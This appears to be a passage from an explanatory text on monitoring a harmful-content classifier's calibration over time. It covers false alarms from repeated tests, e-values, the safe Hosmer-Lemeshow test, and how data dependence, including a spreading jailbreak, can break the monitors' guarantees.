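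Repeating a check over time raises the chance of a false alarm, just as running many tests at once does. If the company tests a new batch of labels every month at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that daily calibration checks at this level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

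If the company adds each month's labels to the old ones and retests the whole set, the results are correlated, so false alarms build up more slowly. Even so, ten tests on the growing sample raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19 percent. The company could divide the 5 percent false-alarm rate among a fixed number of tests, but monitoring usually has no planned end. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) explain in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that classical tests are valid only if the analyst fixes the evaluation period in advance.

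### What e-values offer

An e-value measures evidence in a way that allows repeated looks. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like a bet against the classifier. Suppose the score is p, and a sceptic believes the true harm rate is q. After each conversation, the sceptic's money is multiplied by

q / p if the conversation is harmful, or (1 − q) / (1 − p) if it is harmless

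For example, suppose tier 5's repaired score is 0.22 and the sceptic suspects a rate of 0.37. Each harmful conversation multiplies the sceptic's money by 1.68, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.81. If the score is right, the average multiplier is 0.22 × 1.68 + 0.78 × 0.81 = 1, so the sceptic cannot expect to profit. The money grows 26-fold if 19 of the next 50 conversations are harmful, but shrinks by 93 percent if only 11 are.

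If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. The company can therefore raise an alarm at that point and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent over the whole life of the monitor. E-values from successive months multiply, so a 4 in one month and a 6 in the next give 24, which is enough for an alarm.

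*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) adds that an average of e-values is also a valid e-value, even if they depend on each other. Averaging removes the need for a separate multiple-testing correction, but it weakens strong evidence from a single tier. If tier 5 has an e-value of 26 and the other four tiers have 1 each, the average is only 6.

### The safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test and its costs

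The sceptic has to choose q before seeing the outcome. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023) learn q from the data in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*. Their test fits isotonic regression to a random half of the cases, uses the fitted rates to bet on the other half, and averages the results over many random splits. It needs no bins, so nobody can choose bins to get the answer they want.

The result of the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test can depend heavily on how the bins are formed. Researchers recalibrated a model's predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, then ran the test with 80 reasonable ways of forming bins. The p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91. The safe test gave an e-value of 20.04, just over the threshold, and it varied only from about 16 to 27 across different random splits.

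The safe test has less power than an ordinary test. In the invented bet on tier 5, an e-value of 26 corresponds to a p-value of at most 1/26, or about 0.04, while an ordinary one-sided test on the same 50 conversations gives 0.008. In simulations with calibrated predictions, the safe test rejected calibration at most 1 percent of the time, below the permitted 5 percent. Henzi and colleagues found that the test reliably detected slight miscalibration with more than 2,000 cases but had less power in smaller samples. More than a third of the simulated cases had the outcome, so a company with a 4 percent base rate would probably need many more cases.

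The safe test is also designed for a fixed batch, so the company can't recalculate it as the data set grows and stop when the result is favorable. The company can instead calculate a separate e-value for each month's new labels and multiply the e-values together, or use earlier months' labels to choose the next month's bets.

Monitors built for continuous data can be slow too. Farran simulated 10,000 data streams, and the e-value monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8 percent of them. It took 77 observations on average to detect an abrupt change, but 1,919 to detect one that began in part of the data and spread. At 1,000 labels a month, collecting that many would take nearly two months. Another method, ADWIN, was faster in both cases and had fewer false alarms, but it offers no guarantee over unlimited monitoring. Farran's monitor also reacts to any change in calibration, so an alarm may mean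 the scores have improved.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data may break. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor whose guarantee relies on every ordering of the data being equally likely. On artificial data with this property, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data such as weather and traffic records, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, although the guarantee allows about 7. Genuine changes in the real data may have caused some of these alarms, but a further experiment ruled them out as the only cause. The monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no change when it was applied to a model that kept adjusting itself.

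In some runs, the automatic response to the alarms did more damage than the original problem. On the weather data, it multiplied the size of one brief error by about 12. The first response to a safety monitor's alarm should therefore be to collect more labels, not to change the scores automatically.

The test's assumptions can also fail when conversations depend on each other. If one user sends ten harmful messages in a row, each makes the next more likely than its score suggests, and a sceptic betting against the scores would win money even if they were right on average. Sampling one conversation per user only reduces this problem, because a new jailbreak can spread among many users in a day. Han and Qu recommend running the monitor exactly as deployed on data with no real change and reporting how often it raises an alarm. The company could do this by taking old labelled conversations from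 a period it believes was stable and replaying them twice, first in shuffled order and then in their original order. If only the second replay sets off alarms, either the period was less stable than the company thought or the conversations depend on each other too much for the 5 percent guarantee to hold.
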